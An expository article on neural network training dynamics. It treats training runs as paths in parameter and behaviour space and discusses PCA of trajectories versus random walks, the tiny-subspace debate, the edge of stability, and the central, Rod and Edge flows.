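# Training dynamics as trajectories in parameter space and behaviour space

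## A model in training as a moving point

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its weights, the adjustable constants inside it, determine which function it computes. Their number ranges from a few dozen in a toy network to billions in a large language model. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good. The study of training dynamics is about this process as much as its result. The basic idea is to treat the full list of weights as the coordinates of a point, which moves as the network trains.

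### Loss, gradient and step

Training needs a number to push down. The loss, L(θ), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on a set of examples. For each weight one can ask how fast the loss rises when that weight alone goes up slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, ∇L(θ), and it points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

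θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps, and η is the step size, or learning rate.

A full dataset is usually too large to process at every step, so each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. The minibatch gradient matches the full-dataset gradient on average but is somewhat off on any particular step, and this error is called minibatch noise. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that an update using the full dataset is a deterministic map from one point to the next. Using minibatches makes the map random.

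The randomness comes from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. *SOLAR* (2026), which introduces a method for adjusting learning rates during training, reports that the same 130-million-weight language model finished at a perplexity of 22.95 with seed 42 and 22.79 with seed 52. Perplexity measures error in predicting text, so lower is better. The scores are close, but the two models may still differ in other ways.

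As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called gradient flow, which follows the equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that for smooth networks and a loss with a lower bound, exactly one such curve starts from each point and continues for all time. Theorists like gradient flow for this reason, though nobody trains a network with it.

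The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point, and the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature there. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and it measures the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most strongly.

### Parameter space and behaviour space

Parameter space has one axis for every weight. A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one training step, is a point in this space, and the sequence of points a training run passes through is its trajectory.

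These coordinates are hard to interpret. An observer learns nothing from a change of 0.01 in one weight out of a billion, and people care about a model mostly for what it does. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) starts from the same mismatch between parameter space, where optimisation happens, and the learned function, which is the object of interest. Researchers therefore keep a second set of coordinates, the model's outputs at every checkpoint on a fixed collection of inputs called the probe set.

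A classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses produces three probabilities for each photograph. On a probe set of 100 photographs, a checkpoint of this classifier therefore produces 300 numbers, which are its position in behaviour space. Only 200 of them are independent, because the three probabilities for each photograph sum to one. For a language model, the coordinates could be the log-probabilities it assigns to a fixed list of sentences. Papers also call behaviour space "prediction space", "function space" or "log-likelihood space".

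Each checkpoint gives one point in each space, so a training run traces two paths. The weights determine the outputs, so the path in parameter space determines the path in behaviour space. Many weight settings can produce the same behaviour, so the reverse is not true. Behaviour space also depends on the choice of probe set. If the 100 photographs all show animals in daylight, the classifier can get much better at night scenes without moving in behaviour space.

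### A model with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, and the output s = ab. One can read it as two linear neurons in a chain, where one multiplies the input by a and the next multiplies the result by b. There is a single training example, with input 1 and target 1, so the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

Theorists have long used this toy model to study training. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) uses it as an opening example, and Hofmann's *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) works out much of its behaviour exactly. The model's parameter space is a plane, so it can be drawn on paper. If the probe set contains only the input 1, the behaviour space is a line.

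Write r = ab − 1 for the error. The gradient is then

∂L/∂a = rb,  ∂L/∂b = ra

Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, which accounts for most of the model's interesting behaviour. The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Each branch is the floor of a curved valley. The gradient is also zero at the origin, which is a saddle point.

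Training starts at a = 1, b = 0, with η = 0.1. The output is 0 and the error is −1. Because b is zero, the gradient with respect to a is zero, and the first step goes straight up the plane to (1, 0.1). The second step goes to (1.009, 0.19), with a now moving slightly because b is no longer zero. The path keeps bending to the right as it climbs, until it meets the valley floor. On the line of outputs, the same run moves from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and so on towards 1.

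Gradient flow from the same start gives a path that one can write down without simulating anything. The two weights obey da/dt = −rb and db/dt = −ra, and so

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(−rb) − 2b(−ra) = 0

The quantity a² − b² stays constant throughout training. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives the same result for any target and calls this quantity the imbalance. The target enters the equations only through r, which cancels.

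Every gradient-flow path in the plane thus lies on a curve a² − b² = constant, so the starting point determines where on the valley floor the run ends. From (1, 0) the constant is 1, and the endpoint must satisfy ab = 1 and a² − b² = 1. The solution with positive a is roughly (1.27, 0.79). From (2, 0) the constant is 4 and the endpoint is about (2.06, 0.49). On the line of outputs, both runs go from 0 to 1, differing only in speed. The output changes at the rate ds/dt = (1 − s)(a² + b²), which is 1 at the start of the first run and 4 at the start of the second.

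The two endpoints also differ in curvature. On the valley floor, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, because moving along the floor doesn't change the loss, and the other is a² + b². The sharpness is therefore about 2.2 at the first endpoint and 4.5 at the second, although the two models compute the same function.

Finite steps break the conservation law. According to Hofmann, each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly (1 − η²r²). In the run above, with η = 0.1, the first step reduces a² − b² from 1 to 0.99, and it is about 0.96 by the time the run settles on the valley floor. It barely changes near the floor, where r is close to zero. Gradient flow is therefore a good approximation here for small η, though finite steps always bring the weights closer to equal size than the flow does.

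### What else decides the next step

In plain full-batch gradient descent with a fixed η, the pair (a, b) is enough to predict the next step, but predicting it for the methods people use on large networks requires more information.

Many optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, known as momentum, and step along that average. At each step, suppose the optimizer multiplies the old average by 0.9 and adds the new gradient. Two runs of the toy model are both at (1, 0), where the gradient in b is −1, but the first has an average of zero and the second has an average of −1 in b. With η = 0.1, the first run moves to b = 0.1 and the second to b = 0.19. The runs move from the same point in parameter space to different points, which two gradient-flow curves can never do.

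AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) gives the update rule, in which each weight moves by η times m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero and shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A 17-weight classifier in *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) has a stored state of 51 numbers, 17 for the weights and 34 for the averages. The optimiser's share can be even larger at large scale, because engineers often store the weights in low precision and the optimiser's numbers in high precision. *FastPersist* (2024) reports 2 bytes per weight for the model and 12 for Adam, the method from which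 AdamW derives.

Some people do discard this memory. On a machine with little power or bandwidth, saving only the weights may be the realistic option, according to *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), and the averages are then lost when training resumes. In the KOMET experiments, which train tiny networks on a sequence of related datasets, carrying the averages over from one dataset to the next cut the number of passes through the data about ninefold. Because the networks are so small, that figure should not be taken as typical.

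The step count also matters, because most runs follow a schedule that raises or lowers η during training. The run's position in the data matters too. *Check-N-Run* (2020), a system for saving large recommendation models during training, records which examples the run has already read, partly to avoid training on the same example twice after an interruption.

The full training state is therefore the weights, the optimiser's averages, the step count, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. Kim's analysis confirms that two runs follow identical paths if they resume from the same weights and averages, with the same settings, counters and randomness. A trajectory in parameter space shows only the weights, so an observer who has nothing else cannot always work out why the model moved as it did.

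### Training as a kind of mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare at length a model in training to a moving object in mechanics. The model moves through parameter space as the object moves through physical space, though in discrete updates. Gradients correspond to the fields that carry the forces acting on the object, and the model settles at a local minimum of the loss as the object comes to rest at a minimum of potential energy. They propose the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they hope for.

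The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a planet keeps moving when no force acts on it, whereas a model under plain gradient descent stops. Farid's version is more exact. It describes gradient flow as the motion of an overdamped particle, like a marble sinking through syrup, with speed rather than acceleration proportional to the force. Momentum restores a little inertia. Training also differs from the textbook cases because each minibatch gives a slightly different loss and the schedule changes the rule of motion during the run.

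Noether's theorem, which ties each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity, carries over to training only in part. The toy model seems to fit, because multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, and a² − b² is the matching conserved quantity. Simon and colleagues present such constants as an instance of Noether's principle. Nguyen and Montúfar find a looser relation. Under gradient flow, independent conservation laws always come with independent symmetries of the loss, but a symmetry need not come with a conservation law. Their counterexample replaces a and b with two-by-two matrices, which gives the network four independent symmetries of this kind but only three conserved quantities.

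Training is easier to observe than most physical systems. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about the process is hidden. The researcher writes the update rule, so nobody has to infer the equations of motion, and can record every weight, gradient and loss value. In their view, the difficulty is complexity, because an enormous number of weights interact nonlinearly and the data has no known simple description.

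There is also evidence that the path holds information that the usual performance scores don't capture. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated running robot with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, then briefly raised the learning rate once. One of the three, PPO, collapsed and did not recover, while the other two carried on. All three had been earning comparable rewards before the spike, so nobody could have identified the fragile run from its score. The result comes from a single benchmark, and the algorithms differ in many ways.

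Nobody can draw the path of a network with a billion weights, so its shape has to be measured, and it may or may not be simple. Another question is what drives the path, and whether any equation predicts it as well as a² − b² predicts the toy example. A harder question is how small steps can produce something new, such as a skill the model lacked a thousand steps earlier. Some of what matters may not appear on the path in either space, because a trajectory leaves out part of the training state and a probe set leaves out most of what a model could do.

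## Measuring the path through parameter space

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million weights, so a training run traces a curve in 25 million dimensions. Researchers summarize such a curve in two main ways. One is to look for the few directions along which the checkpoints spread out most. The other is to ignore the axes and compare the checkpoints in pairs.

### Principal components of a run

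Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest spread in a dataset. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) trace its use on training runs to a 2016 workshop paper by Eliana Lorch.

Principal component analysis represents n checkpoints of a model with d weights as n rows of d numbers, then subtracts the average checkpoint from every row to centre the points on the origin. The first principal component is the direction along which the sum of squared distances from the origin is largest. The second is the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component's share of the total squared distance is its explained variance. Papers usually plot the checkpoints' coordinates along the first two components and report the shares.

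The textbook method computes the components from the d × d covariance matrix, which for ResNet-50 would have over 600 trillion entries. The components can instead be computed from an n × n matrix that holds the inner product of every pair of centred checkpoints and has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Each of its eigenvectors has one number per checkpoint, and summing the checkpoints with those numbers as coefficients gives the matching direction in parameter space. Because the checkpoints are centred, n of them can never yield more than n − 1 components, however many weights the model has.

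Variance shares can miss the structure of a path, as the two-weight model from the previous section shows. Three points on its gradient-flow path are the start at (1, 0), an intermediate point at (1.08, 0.40) and the endpoint at (1.27, 0.79). The first principal component of these points has a slope of about three and accounts for over 99% of the variance. The path is part of a hyperbola and curves along its whole length, but this curvature accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Neither the components nor their shares give the conserved quantity a² − b², which determines where the run ends.

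### The trajectory map

Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, work with pairs instead. They treat each checkpoint as an arrow from the origin of parameter space, where every weight is zero, and compute the cosine of the angle between every two arrows:

C(i, j) = θᵢ · θⱼ / (‖θᵢ‖ ‖θⱼ‖)

They call the resulting grid a trajectory map. An entry of 1 means two checkpoints point the same way from the origin, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average over the whole grid is the mean directional similarity.

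For ResNet-50, trained with a standard recipe for 90 passes through the ImageNet photographs, the average was 0.764. It rose to 0.901 without momentum, to 0.931 without weight decay (the slight shrinking of every weight at each step), and to 0.979 without either. Removing both also lowered accuracy on test images from 76% to just under 69%. The standard recipe produced the most accurate of the four models and the path that turned the most.

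In the standard run, the angle between the current and initial weights stopped growing at around pass 30, though the path kept getting longer. The later movement was mostly jitter. The net movement in one pass usually made an angle of more than 90° with that of the previous pass, partly undoing it. Singh and colleagues attribute this to oscillation along sharp directions.

They also mapped Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights. In three of the maps, the average rose with model size, from 0.678 to 0.759 to 0.815.

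These averages can be high even when the path is tangled, because an arrow from the origin includes the initial weights. If the initial weights form an arrow of length 10 and training never strays more than 1 from its tip, any two checkpoints have a cosine of at least 0.98. Singh and colleagues use this effect to explain the trend with model size. In a layer of width n, each initial weight is about 1/√n in size and training changes it by at most about 1/n, so in a very wide network the cosine with the starting point approaches 1 whatever the network learns. The rise across the Pythia models may therefore reflect how large the initial weights are compared with the changes, and it is weak evidence that bigger models travel in straighter lines. Singh and colleagues' relative map is better for judging straightness because it subtracts the initial weights first.

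In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues tested how much of the network still has to change once the direction has settled. They trained a smaller network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and at various points froze everything except the 1,376 scaling and shifting constants in its normalisation layers, about 0.5% of the weights. Freezing at the start gave 54.8% accuracy, against 91.2% for full training. Freezing at pass 40 of 160 came within 2 points of full training, and freezing after pass 80 left no gap. Freezing hurt more on ImageNet, where doing so at pass 30 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 10 points. Late in training, then, updating a tiny set of weights can be enough, but this doesn't show that an ordinary run changes only those weights.

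### A random walk looks low-dimensional too

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA would find if the weights learned nothing and moved at random. Their result is a serious problem for anyone who infers structure from a PCA plot.

At each step a random walk adds a fresh random vector, of length about 1, to its position. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two of these vectors are almost exactly at right angles. The positions after s and t steps, with s smaller than t, have their first s steps in common, and nothing else contributes to their inner product, which is therefore about s. So before centring, the n × n matrix has the entry min(s, t) in row s and column t, and it is practically the same for every such walk. After centring, its eigenvectors are cosine waves in time, its k-th eigenvalue is about n²/(π²k²), and the eigenvalues sum to about n²/6.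 Dividing one by the other gives the share of the k-th component:

share(k) = 6 / (π²k²)

The first principal component of the random walk holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Twelve components hold about 95% and 66 hold about 99%, whether the space has ten thousand dimensions or ten billion. Yet every step is at right angles to all the others, so the walk uses as many dimensions as a path with that many steps can.

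The plotted path is also misleading. After t steps of an n-step random walk, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Plotting one component against another therefore gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at different rates along two axes. For the first two components the curve is a parabola, since cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1. This arc can look like a network moving in one direction, turning and then settling, even though the steps are random. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions produced the same arc, and its curves matched the formula almost exactly. The result holds for any random steps with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps.

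Making the random walk more like training has a limited effect on the share of variance each principal component explains. Adding momentum leaves the shares unchanged in the limit of a long walk. With a steady drift, the first component captures the drift and the rest behave like those of a plain walk. A walk pulled towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss at first behaves like a plain walk, but later wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum, and the shares become more even.

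Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared real training with a random walk. They recorded ResNet-50's parameters at every step over three stretches of 1,500 steps, and used a random projection to reduce each checkpoint to 30,000 numbers so that PCA was feasible. The trajectory resembled a random walk with a large drift. The first component explained more of the variance than it would in a pure random walk, especially late in training, and the other components followed the random-walk curve. This suggests that the run moved consistently in one direction, while PCA could not distinguish the rest of its movement from noise.

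A training path should therefore be called low-dimensional only if its variance is concentrated in fewer components than that of a random walk with the same momentum, step-size schedule and number of checkpoints. Either the first three components should hold clearly more than 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, or clearly fewer than 66 components should account for 99% of it. The projected curves should also differ from cosines. If only the first component exceeds its threshold, the finding is drift. Paths of outputs in behaviour space need a similar check.

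The average cosine in a random walk's relative trajectory map depends on the schedule of step sizes. For steps of constant size, Singh and colleagues derived a map in which the cosine between steps s and t is √(s/t) and the average is 2/3. If the steps shrink tenfold at passes 30 and 60, as ResNet-50's learning rate did, their formula gives an average of roughly 0.8, because the walk hardly moves after pass 30. Singh and colleagues matched the walk's schedule to ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50's relative maps still showed much more agreement in direction than the walk's, so by this measure its path was straighter than a random walk's.

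Papers still often claim that paths are low-dimensional. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tune a single input vector until a frozen language model reproduces a given text from it, lengthening the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The path is traced by an input vector with 2,048 to 4,096 coordinates rather than by weights, but the statistics are the same. They call the paths low-dimensional because 30 to 100 components explain 99% of the variance, but a random walk needs only about 66. The language model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 83, so its paths were no lower-dimensional than a random walk, while SmolLM2-1.7B averaged 33, well below the random walk. The share of variance explained can also be a poor guide to how many components matter. For Llama, reproducing the text almost perfectly took substantially more than the 83 components that held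 99% of the variance.

### Does learning happen in a few directions?

Neither PCA nor the trajectory map uses the loss, so both can describe where the weights went without showing which part of the movement lowered the loss. PCA may even favour movement that hardly affects it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that a random walk in a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others soon stops spreading in the steep directions, and after enough steps the shallow ones dominate the principal components.

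The best-known claim about a small subspace is that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in the steep directions. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, started from the fact that a classifier's Hessian typically has a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, and many small ones. They trained several networks on ten-class image tasks and measured how much of the full-dataset gradient lay in the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors. The fraction started small and quickly rose close to 1. This space also stayed roughly in place after about the first hundred steps, whereas the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

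A small step along the negative gradient lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in the top subspace, a step that uses only that part should lower the loss by nearly as much. They conclude that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace, but note that this assumes the linear approximation holds.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the idea directly. They trained three small classifiers with ordinary minibatch steps until over 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top subspace, which had one direction per class. They then continued training in two ways, recomputing the subspace at every step. When they kept only the part of each update inside the top subspace, the loss stopped falling and in the long run rose slowly. When they kept only the small remainder, the networks learned as well as with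 ordinary training. The networks were far from fully trained at the switch, with one at 53% training accuracy and another at 69%.

How can nearly the whole gradient be useless? Song and colleagues explain it with a valley that has one steep direction, x, and one shallow direction, y:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

With η = 0.0001, each full-batch step shrinks x by 10% and y by only 0.01%, so x gets close to zero almost at once and the rest of training slowly reduces y. Minibatch noise keeps pushing x slightly away from zero. At the point (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length is in the x direction, but x contributes only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175. Steps restricted to x can't reduce the other 0.125, and the noise soon restores whatever loss they remove.

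This account makes a prediction that Song and colleagues confirmed on a real network. When they switched from minibatches to the full dataset, the alignment vanished almost immediately, and it returned when they switched back. The full-batch and minibatch paths stayed close to each other throughout. The gradient's direction at a given moment is thus a poor guide to where the path is heading. (Full-batch training with large steps also produces the alignment, but there it comes from oscillation along the sharp directions.)

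*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect mathematically for a quadratic loss with any number of dimensions. An update restricted to a given set of directions lowers the expected loss only if the step size is below a limit that depends on the curvature and noise in those directions. When the steep directions are much steeper than the rest, their limit is usually lower. At step sizes between the two limits, a step along the steep directions raises the expected loss, while a step along the others lowers it. Real networks are not quadratic, so the analysis shows how the effect can arise, but experiments are needed to show that it occurs in them.

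Later experiments mostly agree. *BSFA* (2025), which presents a method for speeding up training, tests the effect of scaling the two parts of the update separately. Changing the size of the top part barely altered the speed of convergence, while changing the size of the rest altered it a lot. In *DOME*, Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar subspace from the spread of minibatch gradients, without computing the Hessian, and found that removing it had little effect on optimisation. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to training shared across several machines.

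The top directions still affect training, however. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, repeated the projection test from many starting points in a run. Very early on, the network could learn within the top subspace, and a run confined to it from step 30 kept improving until about step 50. From later starting points, the results matched those of Song and colleagues, and updates that left out the top subspace often reached a lower training loss than ordinary training. With larger learning rates, however, those updates tended to become unstable. The sharpness kept rising past the point where it would have levelled off in ordinary training, so the discarded part of the gradient seems to limit the curvature. When they mixed the two parts of the gradient in different proportions, accuracy on new images was highest with relatively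 more weight on the top part. Their experiments used small networks and a few thousand training images.

### Two different bulks

Song and colleagues call everything outside the top Hessian directions the "bulk", and in their experiments learning happens there. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) uses "bulk" for a different subspace and reports that a network confined to it cannot learn. The two results therefore don't conflict.

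Belrose and Scherlis studied how a small change to the initial weights affects the final weights. They used the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each final weight with respect to each initial weight. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small changes along particular directions. In a network of 4,810 weights trained on small images of handwritten digits, about 3,000 of these factors were almost exactly 1, and the corresponding changes kept virtually the same direction. Belrose and Scherlis call these directions the bulk. Moving the weights along them had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary digits, though it did change the output on white noise.

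Unsurprisingly, a network can't learn by moving only in directions that barely affect its answers. Training outside this bulk worked about as well as unrestricted training. With ten classes, Song and colleagues' convention would give the same network 10 top directions and put the other 4,800 in their bulk. Those 4,800 must include at least 1,790 of the roughly 1,800 directions that Belrose and Scherlis found to be active. Song and colleagues also recomputed their subspace at every step, while Belrose and Scherlis fixed theirs for the whole run.

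These tests are still consistent with some kind of low-dimensional learning, but with hundreds of dimensions rather than the roughly ten that the 2018 paper proposed. In the digit network, about 300 well-chosen directions were enough for effective training, all from those in which training shrinks a nudge to the initial weights. Belrose and Scherlis also cite earlier work in which randomly chosen subspaces of hundreds or a few thousand dimensions were enough for standard image tasks. The active directions seem to depend mainly on the inputs. The bulk was similar in two runs from different random initial weights, and in two runs where one had its labels shuffled, but it nearly disappeared when Belrose and Scherlis replaced the digits with white noise.

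## Equations that predict the path, and where prediction fails

Gradient flow predicts the path of gradient descent only while the steps are short relative to the curvature of the loss. A one-dimensional bowl, L = ½Sx², shows where the prediction breaks down. Its curvature is S everywhere, and gradient flow slides to the bottom at x = 0 whatever the size of S. Gradient descent instead multiplies x by a fixed factor at each step:

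x(t+1) = (1 − ηS) x(t)

If S is below 1/η, x shrinks without changing sign, much as it does under the flow. Between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than the last step did. Above 2/η, each step lands further away on the opposite side, and the run diverges. In many dimensions, the same thing happens along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

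The two-weight model, with output ab and target 1, has minima with sharpness above and below this limit. The sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², and with η = 0.25 the limit is 8. At (2, 1/2) the sharpness is 4.25 and the factor is about −0.06, so a small error almost vanishes in one step. At (3, 1/3) the sharpness is 9.11 and the factor is −1.28, so a small error grows by 28% and changes sign at every step. Gradient flow would settle at either minimum.

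A quadratic approximation therefore wrongly predicts that a run starting near (3, 1/3) diverges. From (3, 0.34), the error grows for about 17 steps, until the output is swinging between roughly 0.14 and 1.85 and the loss has climbed from 0.0002 to 0.37. Then the swings die down, and the run settles near (2.56, 0.39), where the sharpness is 6.7. The run settles because finite steps reduce a² − b², slightly while the error is small and substantially once the swings are large. On the valley floor the sharpness equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so reducing a² − b² moves the run to a flatter minimum, where the swings die out.

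### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that neural networks trained on the full dataset repeatedly go through something similar, in a regime they called the edge of stability. The main difference from the two-weight example is that a network's sharpness usually starts below the limit and rises as the loss falls. Theorists still have no general explanation for that rise.

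In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one such run. They trained a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness reached it at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the Hessian's top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and the loss went up. The sharpness then dropped below 200, the oscillation shrank, and the sharpness began to rise again. The cycle repeated while the loss fell over the long run. At around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached the limit, and the weights started to oscillate in two directions.

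The drop in sharpness comes from a term that the quadratic approximation leaves out. Let θ̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the top eigenvector and x the current displacement along it. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

∇L(θ̄ + xu) = ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + …

The term xSu changes sign with x and produces the back-and-forth motion, while ½x²∇S points the same way on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so this second term moves the weights slightly toward lower sharpness at every step, and doubling the amplitude of the oscillation quadruples this push. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out this mechanism in 2023. It means gradient descent can keep working because its own oscillation holds the sharpness down, whereas older convergence proofs had to assume low sharpness from the start.

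### Averaging out the oscillation

It is hard to predict each swing, especially when several directions oscillate together and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues predict the average path instead. Over a stretch of steps long enough for the swings to cancel, x averages to zero and x² averages to the variance of the oscillation, σ². The averaged update is then

dθ/dt = −η [∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

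where one unit of time is one step of gradient descent. This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, but σ² is still unknown. To find it, they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate −η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖². Setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2 (∇S·∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

The oscillation is exactly large enough to cancel the rise in sharpness. Substituting its size back into the equation removes the part of the downhill motion that would raise the sharpness. The path then moves along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

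With several oscillating directions, a single variance is not enough. Let δ be the displacement of the weights from the centre. The covariance Σ is the average of the matrix δδᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the directions of oscillation and whose eigenvalues are the variances along them. Cohen and colleagues require that no Hessian eigenvalue rises above 2/η, that the weights oscillate only in directions at that limit, and that no variance is negative. These conditions determine Σ uniquely, and the resulting equation is the central flow:

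dθ/dt = −η [∇L(θ) + ½∇⟨H(θ), Σ⟩]

Here H is the Hessian, and ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. When every eigenvalue of H is below the limit, Σ is zero and the central flow is just gradient flow.

The equation separates two effects of the step size. A larger η moves the model faster along its path, but it also lowers the sharpness limit 2/η, which changes the paths the model can take. The equation also accounts for the jagged loss curves of real runs. The loss along the central flow never rises, but the average loss of the actual run is higher by about the sum of the variances of the oscillations divided by η, because the weights oscillate between the valley walls instead of staying on the floor.

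The derivation is heuristic, so the evidence for it is experimental. Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures, including convolutional networks, Transformers and the sequence model Mamba, on a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. Starting from the same weights, the central flow generally stayed close to the real run in parameter space, while gradient flow drifted much further away. The central flow's outputs also generally matched those of the real run, whereas gradient flow took a different path through behaviour space. In the Vision Transformer run, Σ correctly predicted the variance of three simultaneous oscillations, although the individual swings looked erratic. The networks were small because computing the flow requires repeated estimates of the Hessian's top eigenvectors and of third derivatives of the loss.

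The central flow becomes less accurate as η grows. With a very large η, a real run sometimes blows up midway through training, which the central flow never does. The central flow is also less accurate when the gradient has large spikes, and for networks with ReLU units, whose response to their input has a kink. It tends to be more accurate for squared-error loss than for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this.

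### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

Once the sharpness reaches the limit, the central flow holds it exactly there. In a real run, the sharpness overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it for a while. Two models from 2026 track how the oscillation's size changes.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive checkpoints as the ends of a rod, with midpoint θ̄ and half-length vector δ. At the edge of stability δ flips sign at almost every step, which no smooth first-order equation can follow, but the matrix δδᵀ doesn't change when δ flips. Writing M for the smooth version of that matrix and g₊ and g₋ for the gradients at the two ends, their equation for the rod is

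dM/dt = (η²/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − 2M

In Rod Flow, the rod's midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at its two ends, with a small correction for the finite step size η. On a quadratic loss, the rod shrinks when the sharpness is below 2/η and grows when it is above, so this limit follows from the equations and does not have to be imposed separately. In tests on three small networks, Rod Flow tracked gradient descent more closely than the central flow did on a convolutional network, but somewhat less closely on a fully connected network and a Transformer. All of these tests started after the run had settled at the edge of stability.

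That late start hid a flaw in Rod Flow. When *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) started it earlier, the sharpness rose past the limit, just as it does under gradient flow. This happens because the rod's length depends on the size of the gradients at its ends. Before the oscillation develops, those gradients come almost entirely from the ordinary slope of the valley, so the rod's length is roughly constant whatever the sharpness. The rod therefore never grows enough to push the sharpness back down.

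Marion's own model, Edge Flow, has separate equations for the centre, the direction u and the amplitude x. The centre follows the average gradient at θ̄ + xu and θ̄ − xu, and u turns towards the top eigenvector. The amplitude obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

In these equations one step of gradient descent lasts η units of time. The amplitude needs time to grow after the sharpness crosses the limit, so the sharpness overshoots and then oscillates with decreasing swings, as in real runs. But the timing of the swings often doesn't match that of real runs, because it is sensitive to how finely the equations are solved and to the smallest amplitude allowed. The extra detail also makes little difference to the path as a whole. In a test on a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent.

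Edge Flow also suggests a cause for the loss spike that often marks the onset. When x becomes large, the centre must turn sharply, and steps of size η are too coarse for the turn. Marion solved the equation for the centre in smaller steps while keeping the sharpness limit at 2/η. The spike disappeared, and the sharpness still settled at the limit. With η = 0.4, gradient descent and the coarsest version of Edge Flow both diverged, but a version with four substeps per step trained stably. These experiments used a small network and 400 images, so they don't show that this works in large training runs.

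Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, repair Rod Flow and explain how it relates to the central flow. They start from the edge coupling, a function of two points that Litman introduced earlier in the year:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖² / (2η)

The function's gradient is zero exactly when gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two points. In the version of Rod Flow derived from this function, the rod depends on half the difference between the gradients at its two ends. The ordinary slope of the valley is almost the same at both ends, so it nearly cancels, which removes the flaw that Marion found.

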